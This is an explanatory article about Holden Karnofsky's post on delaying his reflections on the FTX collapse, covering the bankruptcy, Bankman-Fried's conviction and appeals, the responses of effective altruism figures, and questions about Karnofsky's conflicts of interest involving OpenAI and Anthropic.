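# Holden Karnofsky's Post "My Takes on the FTX Situation Will (Mostly) Be Cold, Not Hot"

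## FTX, effective altruism and Karnofsky's position in November 2022

"My Takes on the FTX Situation Will (Mostly) Be Cold, Not Hot" is a short post that Holden Karnofsky published on 18 November 2022, one week after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work connected with effective altruism. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most famous donor, and people were asking Karnofsky for his views on the situation. He replied that he would wait weeks or months before saying what had gone wrong. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, where readers' votes give posts and comments a score called karma.

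### The movement and its largest funder

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. It took shape around 2010, partly among Oxford philosophers such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and partly around GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. Much of the early advice concerned global health, where researchers could compare charities by what a donation bought. Over the following decade, many people in the movement adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. In practice, that mostly meant trying to prevent catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilization, chiefly those involving advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

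Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell's work with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple supply most of its money and expect to spend nearly all of their fortune on philanthropy within their lifetimes. In 2022 the organisation had two chief executives. Alexander Berger ran the global health and wellbeing side, and Karnofsky ran the longtermist side, which made grants on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the EA community. Bankman-Fried had just become a major funder in the same areas as Karnofsky, so the collapse of FTX affected Karnofsky's side of the organisation.

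### How Bankman-Fried came to be tied to effective altruism

Bankman-Fried came to effective altruism as a student, when MacAskill suggested earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. He took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. When he left in 2017, he had an offer to become director of business development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that MacAskill had co-founded. Around the same time, he started a trading firm, Alameda Research, and Tara Mac Aulay left her post as the Centre's president to help.

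Alameda's ties to EA went beyond its founders' sympathies. Most of its early employees came from the movement, and the firm presented itself to recruits as a place to do good. Some of its early capital also came from EA circles, including from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to AI safety work. One EA Forum commenter put his contribution at $50 million but gave no source.

For its first big trade, the firm sought to buy bitcoin in the United States and sell it at a higher price in Japan and South Korea. A former employee described the results in a comment on the November 2022 resignation statement by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who had staffed Bankman-Fried's grant programme. By the employee's recollection, the traders never found a way around South Korea's capital controls, but the trade worked in Japan and made somewhere between $10 million and $30 million. The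 firm then lost nearly all of that profit through bad trades and mismanagement before a group of early staff quit in 2018, some of them with warnings about Bankman-Fried. If this account is right, the popular story of a fortune built on one clever trade is mostly wrong, but it is one person's memory, and the employee had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried and was open about being unsure of the amount.

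FTX followed in 2019. It was an exchange, a business that holds customers' money while they trade and charges them trading fees. Alameda was a trading firm, so it made bets and could lose money on them. Bankman-Fried controlled both, Alameda traded on FTX from the start, and some customers sent their FTX deposits to an Alameda account. Ordinary financial regulation would forbid that arrangement. Few people outside the two firms treated it as an emergency at the time, and by early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion.

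Some of this apparent wealth went to the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant programme that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues paid for. It opened in February 2022 and awarded more than $160 million in under nine months. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, led the team, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The Future Fund gave people working on AI safety or pandemic prevention a second very large funder.

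### The collapse

FTX went from a solvent reputation to bankruptcy in nine days.

- **2 November 2022.** The news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. A large part of the firm's assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued, so a fall in the price of FTT could leave Alameda unable to pay its debts.
- **6 November.** Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, worth more than $500 million. Alameda offered to buy the tokens at $22 each, but the two sides reached no deal. Other holders sold, and FTX customers rushed to withdraw about $5 billion.
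- **8 November.** FTX stopped paying withdrawals. Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy the company.
- **9 November.** Binance looked at FTX's books and pulled out.
- **10 November.** The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Karnofsky published his first statement.
- **11 November.** FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried stepped down. Soon afterwards someone, possibly an insider, drained several hundred million dollars from what remained.
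- **17 November.** The new chief executive, who had earlier steered the remains of Enron through bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls."

FTX could not repay its customers because it had passed their deposits to Alameda, about $10 billion by estimates made that week. Alameda had spent much of the money on repaying its own lenders and on investments it could not quickly sell. Throughout the week, Bankman-Fried insisted, in public and in messages to a Vox reporter, that he could still raise the money he needed. He told the reporter that his biggest regret was filing for bankruptcy.

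The Future Fund stopped work at once. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many it had already committed to. Organisations that had hired people relying on a Future Fund award did not know whether they would receive the rest of the money, or whether they might have to return what they had already received.

### The criminal case

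In November 2022, nobody outside a small circle could be certain that there had been a crime. A year later, a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts. According to AllSides' *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence* (2024), these included wire fraud against FTX's customers, wire fraud against Alameda's lenders, and conspiracy to commit securities fraud against FTX's investors. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

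Bankman-Fried appealed, mainly on the grounds that Kaplan had kept the jury from hearing evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. The argument has some basis, since some of the assets he bought later rose a great deal in value, and the bankruptcy estate has been able to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022.

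The appeals court rejected Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal on 12 June 2026. The judges held that the government did not need to prove he intended to cause loss. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), they reasoned that the fraud on customers was complete as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, quotes the court's finding that any later rise in the assets' value was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud." The court also upheld the forfeiture order as constitutional and permitted by statute, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

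ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that a federal judge had already refused Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026 and rejected his claim to have found new witnesses who would clear him. In the week of the appeal ruling, news came out that he had asked President Trump for a pardon. RTTNews' *Appeals Court Upholds Sam Bankman-Fried Fraud Conviction* (2026) described his chances as slim because Trump had hinted that he did not plan to grant one.

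On 10 September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, the petition centers on whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial for obtaining money by deceit. Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) quotes his lawyer, Jeffrey Fisher, telling CNN that if losses are irrelevant to guilt, prosecutors should not have been free to suggest to the jury that people lost money. Bankman-Fried also challenges the $11 billion forfeiture as an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment, but he does not deny in either argument that the money was moved.

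### What Karnofsky and others wrote in the first days

Karnofsky's statement of 10 November, written as questions and answers, was mainly meant to address grantees' practical concerns. FTX had not yet filed for bankruptcy, and grantees wanted to know whether Open Philanthropy, the movement's other large funder, was in danger too. Open Philanthropy was not in danger, and Karnofsky answered "No" to the question of whether the funds it directed had any exposure to FTX or related entities. He added that Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist areas over the coming decades, but was pausing most new commitments in them for the time being.

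Karnofsky wrote that he had "no special insight" into FTX, that he had read the same tweets and news stories as everyone else, and that not all the facts seemed to be in. He was much firmer on the ethics, and again answered "No" to the question of whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge sums for good causes. He wrote that he disliked reasoning in which the end justifies the means, and that the effective altruism he subscribed to was about "being a good citizen, while ambitiously working toward a better world."

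Karnofsky had expressed this view two months earlier, in an essay about the danger of pushing any single idea of the good to its limit. He argued there that effective altruism works best with a strong dose of pluralism and moderation, and the statement of 10 November repeated the point.

Three days later he edited the statement. After following the coverage, he now thought it "very likely that FTX engaged in outrageous, unacceptable fraud," and he wrote that he was furious at the behaviour of FTX's leaders. He said he would take time to reflect on what this meant for effective altruism and was unsure whether or when he would write more. He pointed readers to a few statements by other people whose general sentiments he shared.

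Karnofsky moved from "I don't know" to "very likely" on the factual question in three days, using only public reports, and the jury later agreed with him. He put off the questions of how a movement devoted to doing good had become so close to Bankman-Fried and what it should change, which no verdict could settle.

Other prominent figures said more, and more emotionally. MacAskill posted a thread on Twitter on 11 November and copied it to the EA Forum. He thought it more likely than not that senior people at FTX had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda, and he promised to apologize if new information cleared them. If the reports were true, he wrote, those involved had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community." He described rage at Bankman-Fried and "self-hatred" for having fallen for the deception. Critics had long worried that people might misuse EA ideas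 to do harm, and MacAskill said he had probably been wrong to think those worries speculative.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was blunter still. He wrote that he was appalled and that no plausible ethics allows a trader who has lost money to take other people's money and gamble with it to try to recover the loss.

All three men condemned fraud without reservation, and at first all three noted that they were relying on press reports. They differed in how personally they wrote. Karnofsky wrote mainly as a funder with grantees to reassure. MacAskill had helped to bring Bankman-Fried into the movement and had advised his grant programme, and readers quickly noticed that MacAskill said little about either in his thread. One of the first commenters told him that, given his position, an account of his own role was much more important than his feelings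 of betrayal, and asked how close he had been to Bankman-Fried and what checks he had made before joining the Future Fund. Another asked about his part in putting Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter. This second commenter later called their own tone too hostile and overconfident, but stood by the questions. MacAskill had responded within days, but his statement left these readers dissatisfied and prompted further questions.

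### The name Cold Takes

The title of the 18 November post is partly a joke about Cold Takes, the blog Karnofsky had written since July 2021. He uses "hot take" for a judgement published within days of an event and "cold take" for one published weeks or months later. In the blog's opening entry, *First Post* (2021), he welcomed readers to a place "where it's always fine to read the post later." He explained there that he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them, sometimes much longer, and tried to publish only what was still worth reading after the delay. This schedule suited his subjects, which included the next ten thousand years, whether life has improved over history, and the case that AI could make this century the most important one for humanity.

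FTX was a different sort of subject, with new revelations arriving several times a day and grantees who needed answers that month, but Karnofsky proposed to treat it in much the same way. The "(Mostly)" in his title was accurate because he had already published one hot take, the edit of 13 November.

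## The post of 18 November 2022 and the first replies

A week after the bankruptcy, people in the EA community were calling for a quick and open discussion of what had gone wrong. Even some who would have preferred to go slowly worried that this would lose the community's trust. In *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*, Karnofsky (2022) offered "a sort of compromise" by quickly publishing an explanation of why he preferred to take his time.

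Karnofsky wanted to put off discussing whether anyone could have prevented the collapse, whether people had taken the warning signs seriously enough, and how to make a repeat less likely. He wanted a good public discussion of these questions eventually, and guessed that things would be calm enough for one in weeks or months. He made an exception for anything "directly and time-sensitively action-relevant," which he would continue to share immediately. The exception plainly covered news for grantees about their funding, but probably not anything he knew about Bankman-Fried's past.

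Karnofsky wrote the post mainly to explain his own behaviour. His second goal was to help readers understand why some other people might be keeping quiet, and his third was to raise considerations that might change a few minds about what to do. He did not ask everyone to follow his example, and wrote that it would be "very weird if the EA Forum were quiet right now."

Several of the first commenters were relieved to hear from Karnofsky at all, and they mostly thanked him for speaking, even though his post argued for waiting. One, jacquesthibs, was happy with the compromise and much preferred it to "radio silence," but noted that it did not answer people's questions. ZacharyRudolph thought the details of FTX mattered less than whether members felt abandoned. A commenter from 80,000 Hours wrote that the charity would also need time to work out what the collapse meant for its career advice.

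The most useful objection came from a reader called MaxRa, who replied that people can offer things in a crisis besides hot and cold takes, meaning assessments of what happened and what follows from it. They can also describe what they are doing about the situation, share details that help others learn from it, or say how they feel. MaxRa gave the example of Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka had written publicly that he might have done too little to pass on his impression of Bankman-Fried, and MaxRa did not expect that statement to look wrong-headed three months later.

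People usually don't need time to reflect before reporting a fact they already know. Someone who heard a complaint about Bankman-Fried in 2018 could report it in an afternoon, even if they needed months to work out what the movement should have done about it. Karnofsky was in this position, because he said in early 2023 that he had heard accusations in 2018 that Bankman-Fried misled people. So each of his reasons for waiting has to be judged separately for conclusions and for facts he already had.

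### Better judgement

Karnofsky's first reason for waiting is that his cold takes are more intelligent. In the days after a shock, he has "tons of quick reactions that tend not to hold up well." Many are emotional, and others overcorrect for his earlier beliefs or overreact to what other people are saying. Waiting also gives him time to get more information and hear other people's perspectives.

Karnofsky writes that when he has to form a belief quickly, he looks for people who have thought about the matter longer and decides which of them to trust. Given more time, he can build his own model and reach an opinion he can stand behind, which he calls "minimal-trust thinking." His example is the hypothesis that AI could make this the most important century in history. He was slower than some to accept it, but he believes he understands it in more detail, and takes it more seriously at gut level,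 than if he had adopted it quickly.

The quick comments of that week give this argument some support. Tobias Häberli, who pressed MacAskill about Twitter in the comments on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), later regretted his tone, as Karnofsky would have predicted, but not his questions. Another reader on that page had asked MacAskill what his responsibilities at the Future Fund were and how often he was in contact with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill would not have needed months of reflection to answer, though a lawyer might have advised him not to.

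Some quick judgements also held up, including Karnofsky's own edit of 13 November, in which he called fraud very likely. MaxRa pointed to early statements by MacAskill, Robert Wiblin and the podcaster Sam Harris that they were unlikely to have to take back. But those were easy moral judgements, because hardly anyone thinks that a trading firm may gamble with customers' deposits. It is much harder to say what a movement should change after a scandal, and on that question Karnofsky's case for waiting seems right to the extent that the wrong lesson would be hard to undo.

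For facts, the argument mostly supports the opposite conclusion. Karnofsky expected to learn from what others wrote in the meantime, especially because they were so keen on hot takes. His cold take therefore relied on other people publishing early. If everyone with first-hand knowledge of Bankman-Fried had waited for more information to come out, much of that information would not have come out. Karnofsky's position was consistent only because he did not recommend it to everybody.

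### Harm and the press

Karnofsky's second reason for waiting was that, with FTX in the news, anything he wrote might reach an inordinate number of people, some of whom had no interest in the truth. He had in mind people who wanted the juiciest possible story and people who wanted to damage effective altruism with accusations that would stick even after someone debunked them. Waiting would shrink the first group in particular, since FTX would stop being a hot topic. It would also give him time to look for wording that made the important points with less risk.

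Karnofsky expected some readers to object that he should not be thinking about public relations at all, and he gave this more space than any other part of the post. He agreed that people who care too much about their image can become slippery and deceptive, and he thought dishonesty was nearly always bad public relations anyway. But he saw no reason to give press coverage zero weight. He had heard people argue that anyone put off an important cause by a bad news story must be superficial, and that the cause did not need them. He did not understand this view, since plenty of people could help with a cause like AI risk without having time to investigate everything for themselves, and first impressions matter to them. He also admitted that he does care about bad press, and compared trying not to care with trying to work every waking hour. He thought it better to deal with the feeling openly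 than to "white-knuckle" his way into ignoring it.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, agreed and went further. In a long reply to Karnofsky, he wrote that the best strategy in a public relations crisis is often to say nothing until the media move on. He gave three further arguments:

- Hot takes provoke hot counter-takes. A movement full of guilt and self-doubt is vulnerable to people with old grievances, who may push through changes that seem righteous at the time and have large hidden costs. Each post may be harmless while the barrage as a whole splits the movement.
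- The EA Forum feels like a friendly space for members, but anyone can quote it out of context. Miller thought that members might, for the time being, have to treat the forum as a public relations outlet.
- Public opinion is real and measurable. Perhaps tens of millions of people had just heard of effective altruism for the first time, and some share of them had formed a bad impression that would last for some length of time. Miller suggested paying for market research to find out how bad the damage was.

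Another commenter, ben.smith, was surprised not to have seen journalists quoting the forum already. Holly Morgan replied that other people had noted a few instances. The risk of being quoted was therefore real, but a few instances are modest evidence that everyone on the forum should write with the press in mind.

Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thanked Miller but was more in favour of hot takes than Miller or Karnofsky, and less worried about public relations. He did not give his reasons. He said he might write more, but would "ironically need to think about it longer" first.

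This reason justifies withholding facts as well as opinions more readily than the others in the post, because an embarrassing fact, such as an ignored warning, makes a much better news story than a reflection on moral philosophy. Miller's version of the argument also gives no point at which the silence should end. If silence works because the media lose interest, a candid account six months later would bring them back. Karnofsky avoided this problem by saying publicly that he expected to write something, and roughly when, which made his silence easier to trust because readers could hold him to it.

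### Honesty, workload and two forecasts

Karnofsky's third reason was that he writes more honestly when he has time. He wrote that he is less likely to say what he really thinks when he is rushed or afraid of bad-faith readers. He also suspected that knowing he had a "particularly large and hard-to-model audience" would influence him without his noticing. He said he tries to be open in everything he publishes, but that this takes effort as well as good intentions, and that more time lets him check whether he really stands behind an opinion.

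This reasoning is plausible for an essay about his own movement's failings, though a writer can also spend the extra months making a statement smoother, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. The reasoning is weak as a case for delaying facts. Haste can distort how someone describes a meeting, but usually less than it distorts an opinion about what the meeting meant, and memories of 2018 would not improve with time. Waiting also doesn't remove confidentiality limits, which later restricted what he could say about OpenAI.

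A few days later another commenter, abergal, also announced a decision to wait, but for different reasons. abergal planned to discuss FTX publicly within several months, did not totally agree with Karnofsky's explanations, and apologized for the frustration the delay would cause. Neither abergal nor Karnofsky mentioned legal advice, but MaxRa noted in passing that some people with details to share might face legal risk. Legal risk is probably the best argument for withholding facts in particular, since a court can use a dated recollection in ways that it can't use a general reflection on ethics.

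Karnofsky's last reason was that he was busy setting policies for people who had lost FTX money, rethinking Open Philanthropy's funding standards, and deciding which public statements were urgent. He wrote that reflecting on lessons was very important in the long run, but that other work was more pressing that week. This is a strong reason to postpone reflection, and also to postpone stating facts if checking them meant searching through years of email. But it hardly explains leaving out a paragraph of things he remembered, since he had time to write more than a thousand words on why he would not yet comment.

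Karnofsky ended by saying that he expected to publish his reflections on FTX within the next few months, or to endorse someone else's if they captured enough of his own. He guessed that his next major public piece would be about AI risk, because he had been working on that material for a long time. In a footnote, he worried that once the situation was clearer he would decide that hot takes were better after all, and think, "I really regret giving a case against rashness so rashly."

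### Wei Dai's comparison with OpenAI

The highest-scoring reply of November 2022 came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money. He asked for Karnofsky's "(eventual) take" on five parallels between FTX and OpenAI, which released ChatGPT less than two weeks later.

Karnofsky was a natural person to ask. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended granting it $30 million over three years. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. According to Fortune (2025), he stayed on the board until 2021.

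He answered Wei Dai in March 2023, point by point.

- Wei Dai wrote that EA had inspired or funded both companies. Karnofsky thought this was wrong about OpenAI, because the grant was a small fraction of its funding and, in his view, never crucial. That deals with "funded" better than with "inspired." The write-up by Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us," and the case for the grant hinged on gaining a say in safety and governance.
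- Both companies, Wei Dai wrote, took big risks with other people's lives or money. Karnofsky found this fair in so far as a company that trains ever larger AI models poses big risks to the world. He thought even OpenAI's existing products did some harm, through hype and by speeding up the field, though he admitted that this was an unusual standard to hold a company to.
- Wei Dai also saw an attempt at regulatory capture in both cases, meaning that a company wins over those who are supposed to control it. Karnofsky asked where the regulator was, and knew of no sense in which OpenAI had "captured" him or anyone else.
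- On the departure of many employees over safety, ethics or governance, Karnofsky wrote only that he could not comment.
- Finally, Wei Dai wrote that the public knew few details of these concerns, partly because of non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which people promise not to criticise a company. Karnofsky did not know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one. He gave two other reasons for being careful about OpenAI in public. Careless talk about important organisations causes drama and drains people's time, and he was not free to share what he had learned on the board or from his wife, a former employee.

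The claim about regulatory capture had already puzzled another reader, Evan R. Murphy, because Wei Dai's link led to a discussion of hiring and conflicts of interest. Ofer replied that the "regulator" was Karnofsky himself, who was on the board to influence safety. After he joined, OpenAI made his then fiancée, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario vice presidents. Ofer thought it plausible that OpenAI did so partly in the hope of influencing Karnofsky. The only evidence Ofer had for this motive was the order of events, and Dario was already a researcher at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant. Murphy accepted that the term could cover a company's board or funder. Ofer's concern is worth asking about, but it is more accurately called a conflict of interest.

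Wei Dai posted two short updates for Karnofsky in the thread in May 2024. The first was that a second wave of people had resigned from OpenAI in protest at what they saw as too little attention to safety, which Wei Dai noted had not happened at FTX. The second was that details of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements had come out. Wei Dai had therefore been right in 2022 about a fact that a former board member did not know. The parallel between OpenAI and FTX is weak on funding and regulation, and nobody in the exchange accused OpenAI of anything like taking customers' deposits. It is strongest on secrecy, because in both cases people with first-hand concerns had left and outsiders heard few of the details.

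The exchange is also a small test of Karnofsky's policy. Apart from his remark about hype, little in the answer seems to have needed four months of thought. He already knew in November that he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement and that he was bound by confidentiality. By the time he answered, most readers had moved on, including the friendly ones. In a later copy of the thread, Wei Dai's question has 105 karma and the answer has 3.

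### Conflicts of interest

Less than half an hour after the post went up, a reader, supesanon, told Karnofsky that he seemed to have conflicts of interest of his own, especially in AI safety funding, and asked how he had stayed unbiased. The comment got little attention, and Karnofsky did not reply to it in the thread. The question was reasonable because, although Karnofsky had no stake in FTX, he directed grants on AI risk while his wife helped to run an AI company.

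He had been open about the relationship. Open Philanthropy's 2017 write-up said he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later left to co-found Anthropic, a rival AI company, with Daniela as its president. A comment titled *Who, in practice, pulls the EA-world fire alarm?* quotes an interview from when Anthropic was new, in which Karnofsky said that he and his wife had equity in it and that he was "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be with this organization."

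The questions became more pointed in February 2023, when Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would explore working on safety standards for AI companies. Ofer asked how he would handle his conflicts of interest, and said that Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing "relationship disclosures" in 2017, under Karnofsky's leadership. Ofer worried that because such conflicts mostly work through bias and self-deception, a well-meaning person might help companies design rules that only look strict.

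Karnofsky replied a month later that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said that he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that he might limit himself to advising on standards or decide that he could not work on them at all. He also pointed out that much of the advice on standards would come from employees of AI companies, whose conflict was more direct than his. He did not address Ofer's point about the end of published disclosures. Elsewhere he conceded that he should have mentioned the OpenAI equity in an earlier post, and said that he did not plan to reveal the exact size of his wife's holdings.

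Internally, Open Philanthropy asks staff who investigate grants to disclose family members, partners, close friends, former employers and other possible sources of conflict, and to update the list at least once a year. Its legal team then lists the "material conflicts" that require the investigator to take certain steps. This may work well, but outsiders can't check it as they could check a note attached to a particular grant.

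Later disclosures were fuller. At the top of *We're Not Ready*, a post about whether to pause AI development, Karnofsky (2023) stated that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, published the following April, Karnofsky (2024) said he was leaving Open Philanthropy because he no longer did much grantmaking and people were confused about his role there, which mattered especially given his marriage.

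Adam Scholl, a commenter, found the new job more alarming because Karnofsky would be trying to influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all her shares, which carried important voting rights, and that the decision was hers. He doubted that selling would help much, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He had also said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he expected the policies he favoured to reduce the value of the shares, if they affected it at all. He wrote that his conflict "isn't going away" and that readers would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his arguments.

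That answers supesanon better than a claim to be unbiased would have, though it came eighteen months later and was addressed to someone else. It also shows a limit of the case for cold takes. Waiting may calm a writer down and put off readers looking for sensation, but it doesn't change the writer's financial interests. Karnofsky's became more direct in early 2025, when Anthropic hired him, as Fortune reported.

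## What Karnofsky said about Bankman-Fried in early 2023

Karnofsky kept to the timetable he had set in his November 2022 post. He gave a long interview to Vox on 23 January 2023, 66 days after the post, and wrote up his conclusions in a comment under it on 21 March, after 123 days. A reader, Nathan Young, told him the comment was important enough to be its own post. A few days later, another forum user gathered Karnofsky's remarks into a post, guessing that few people had seen them. Karnofsky had also predicted that his next major public piece would be about AI risk, not FTX. He was right at least that it would not be about FTX, because he shared his reflections on FTX in an interview and forum comments.

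### The Vox interview

Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, interviewed Karnofsky for about an hour in *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* (2023), an episode of Vox's podcast The Gray Area. Vox disclosed in the episode notes that Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, had awarded a grant in August 2022 to Future Perfect, a section of Vox, for a reporting project that had since been paused.

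Karnofsky told Samuel that he sees effective altruism as being ambitious about helping a lot of people. He said this is a good idea "in moderation" and alongside pluralism, which here means caring about several things and listening to several points of view. He compared it to running, where a faster time is better but a runner can still care about other things. He said that someone with an ordinary job and a full life can do a huge amount of good, and he guessed that moderation captures most of the gains and is probably also the way to do the most good in the end.

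If moderation is right because it does the most good, then someone who becomes convinced that recklessness would do more good in their own case no longer has a reason to be moderate. Bankman-Fried was the sort of person who might reason that way. To avoid this problem, Karnofsky would need to argue that other values matter for their own sake. Two months later, he wrote that he wanted to make that case but could not promise to do so soon.

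Karnofsky was also more confident that the world should pay attention to AI and pandemics, whatever one's philosophy, than he was in longtermism. He thought that future people matter, but he had never accepted that bringing as many of them as possible into existence outweighs everything else, a belief that could excuse almost any loss in the present.

Karnofsky said there had been worrying signs about Bankman-Fried. Several people had left Alameda very upset, and some of them had told him what had gone wrong. He could see reasons to imagine "low-integrity behavior," but did not think he had known anything that would have led him to expect what happened or put him in a position to denounce Bankman-Fried. He said some of this now felt regrettable. Karnofsky made these statements seven weeks before the press reported that anyone had warned him.

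### TIME's investigation

TIME published *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* on 15 March 2023, drawing on documents from the period and interviews with seven people. The report gives a fuller account of the 2018 break-up at Alameda and of how much the movement's donors had at stake in the firm. Citing the news site Semafor, TIME reported that Luke Ding, a former currency trader, had invested $6 million and that Jaan Tallinn had lent Alameda $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether, more than double one forum commenter's figure for Tallinn.

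Early executives believed Bankman-Fried had agreed to own 40% of the firm, but two people said he had registered himself as its sole owner. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at the firm, said staff did not know how much money they had, had no clear record of all their trades, and watched Bankman-Fried spend from a single pool that mixed the firm's own capital with its trading capital. Three former employees alleged that he had inappropriate romantic relationships with subordinates.

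In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and threatened to quit if he didn't. He refused the next day, and all four left, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

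Four people told TIME that Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder, and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before that meeting and the months after it. TIME reported much more evidence about MacAskill than about Karnofsky. At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally, and TIME saw an email in which a senior figure in the movement wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor." Karnofsky is mostly just listed among those warned. One source also recalled Bankman-Fried boasting that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his critics, but this is better evidence of how he intimidated people than of what Karnofsky thought. Karnofsky did not answer TIME's questions.

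The sources had warned about Bankman-Fried's honesty and bookkeeping, but none had foreseen the fraud. One said they had no "smoking gun." Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the walkout. Still, the single pool of money uncomfortably resembles what happened later, when Alameda spent FTX customers' deposits.

Some of the people who left also came to doubt their own judgement. West (2023), in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, wrote that he had quit in early 2018 believing Alameda had failed. FTX then grew into a company worth billions. Another former employee had expected Alameda to collapse and thought FTX was a bad idea. This person wrote that criticising Bankman-Fried more harshly after FTX's success would have felt like refusing to learn from having been wrong. Anyone who asked these critics about him in 2021 might therefore have heard a milder account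 than in 2018.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky responded to the report on the EA Forum. He did not remember Mac Aulay contacting him about Bankman-Fried, and he searched his email and found no sign of it, but he was not confident that it had not happened.

Karnofsky remembered accusations in 2018 that Bankman-Fried had communicated in ways that left people confused or misled. Karnofsky often couldn't tell whether Bankman-Fried had been confused himself or had accidentally misled people with accurate statements. He made some effort to understand the complaints but didn't spend much time on them, since Open Philanthropy had no relationship with Bankman-Fried or Alameda. The matter left him "vaguely nervous," and he spoke to some people about it privately. He never concluded that public action was clearly warranted, and he thought at the time that a public attack would have been unfair.

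These answers only partly contradict TIME. The magazine's sources said that Mac Aulay "and others" had warned the three men, and Karnofsky agrees that former Alameda staff had complained to him. The accounts differ on whether Mac Aulay was one of them and how serious the complaints were. Karnofsky recalled ambiguous communication, while the executives called Bankman-Fried a liar in their document. Karnofsky's account may be accurate, because people often soften an accusation when they pass it to someone powerful, but it relies on a five-year-old memory and a search of one inbox.

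He also explained why he had not done more as Bankman-Fried became famous. Nobody had official responsibility for the relationship between FTX and the movement. The public linked the two mainly because Bankman-Fried talked about effective altruism so much. Some people asked him to do it less, but nobody else could control what he said. Open Philanthropy also tries not to use its power as a funder to pressure others. Karnofsky thought that if one of the two big funders in the field had attacked the other, or nudged grantees to refuse its money, people would have seen "strangely territorial behavior" unless the evidence of misconduct was very strong.

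That is a decent explanation for 2022, when the Future Fund was making grants. It doesn't explain 2018, when Bankman-Fried ran a small trading firm that half its staff had just left. For that period, Karnofsky's explanation is that the evidence was weak. Concern about telling grantees what to do is also a better reason to avoid attacking Bankman-Fried publicly than to avoid investigating him privately. Open Philanthropy could have paid someone to interview the people who had left Alameda without telling any grantee what to do. Karnofsky came close to this view in March, when he wrote that he wished he had noticed how closely people were associating Bankman-Fried with effective altruism. He also wished he had tried to learn whether that was bad and whether to distance the movement from him, whoever had caused the association.

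### What he changed his mind about

In a comment on 21 March, Karnofsky listed what he now saw differently. The first item, besides the loss of funding, was the danger of taking a single idea of the good to its limit, which he had written about two months before the collapse. He would keep most of that essay but make its section on how the movement avoids the danger "less reassuring/reassured." He was unsure what to do about the danger but had two ideas. The movement could put more effort into identifying and warning about bad actors. He regretted not having done more about this himself, and he thought recent reports of sexual harassment supported the idea. He could also write a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism," the view that one should always do whatever produces the most total wellbeing, regardless of any other value. He thought he would have to win that argument on its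 merits, because members of the movement don't change their values simply at a leader's request.

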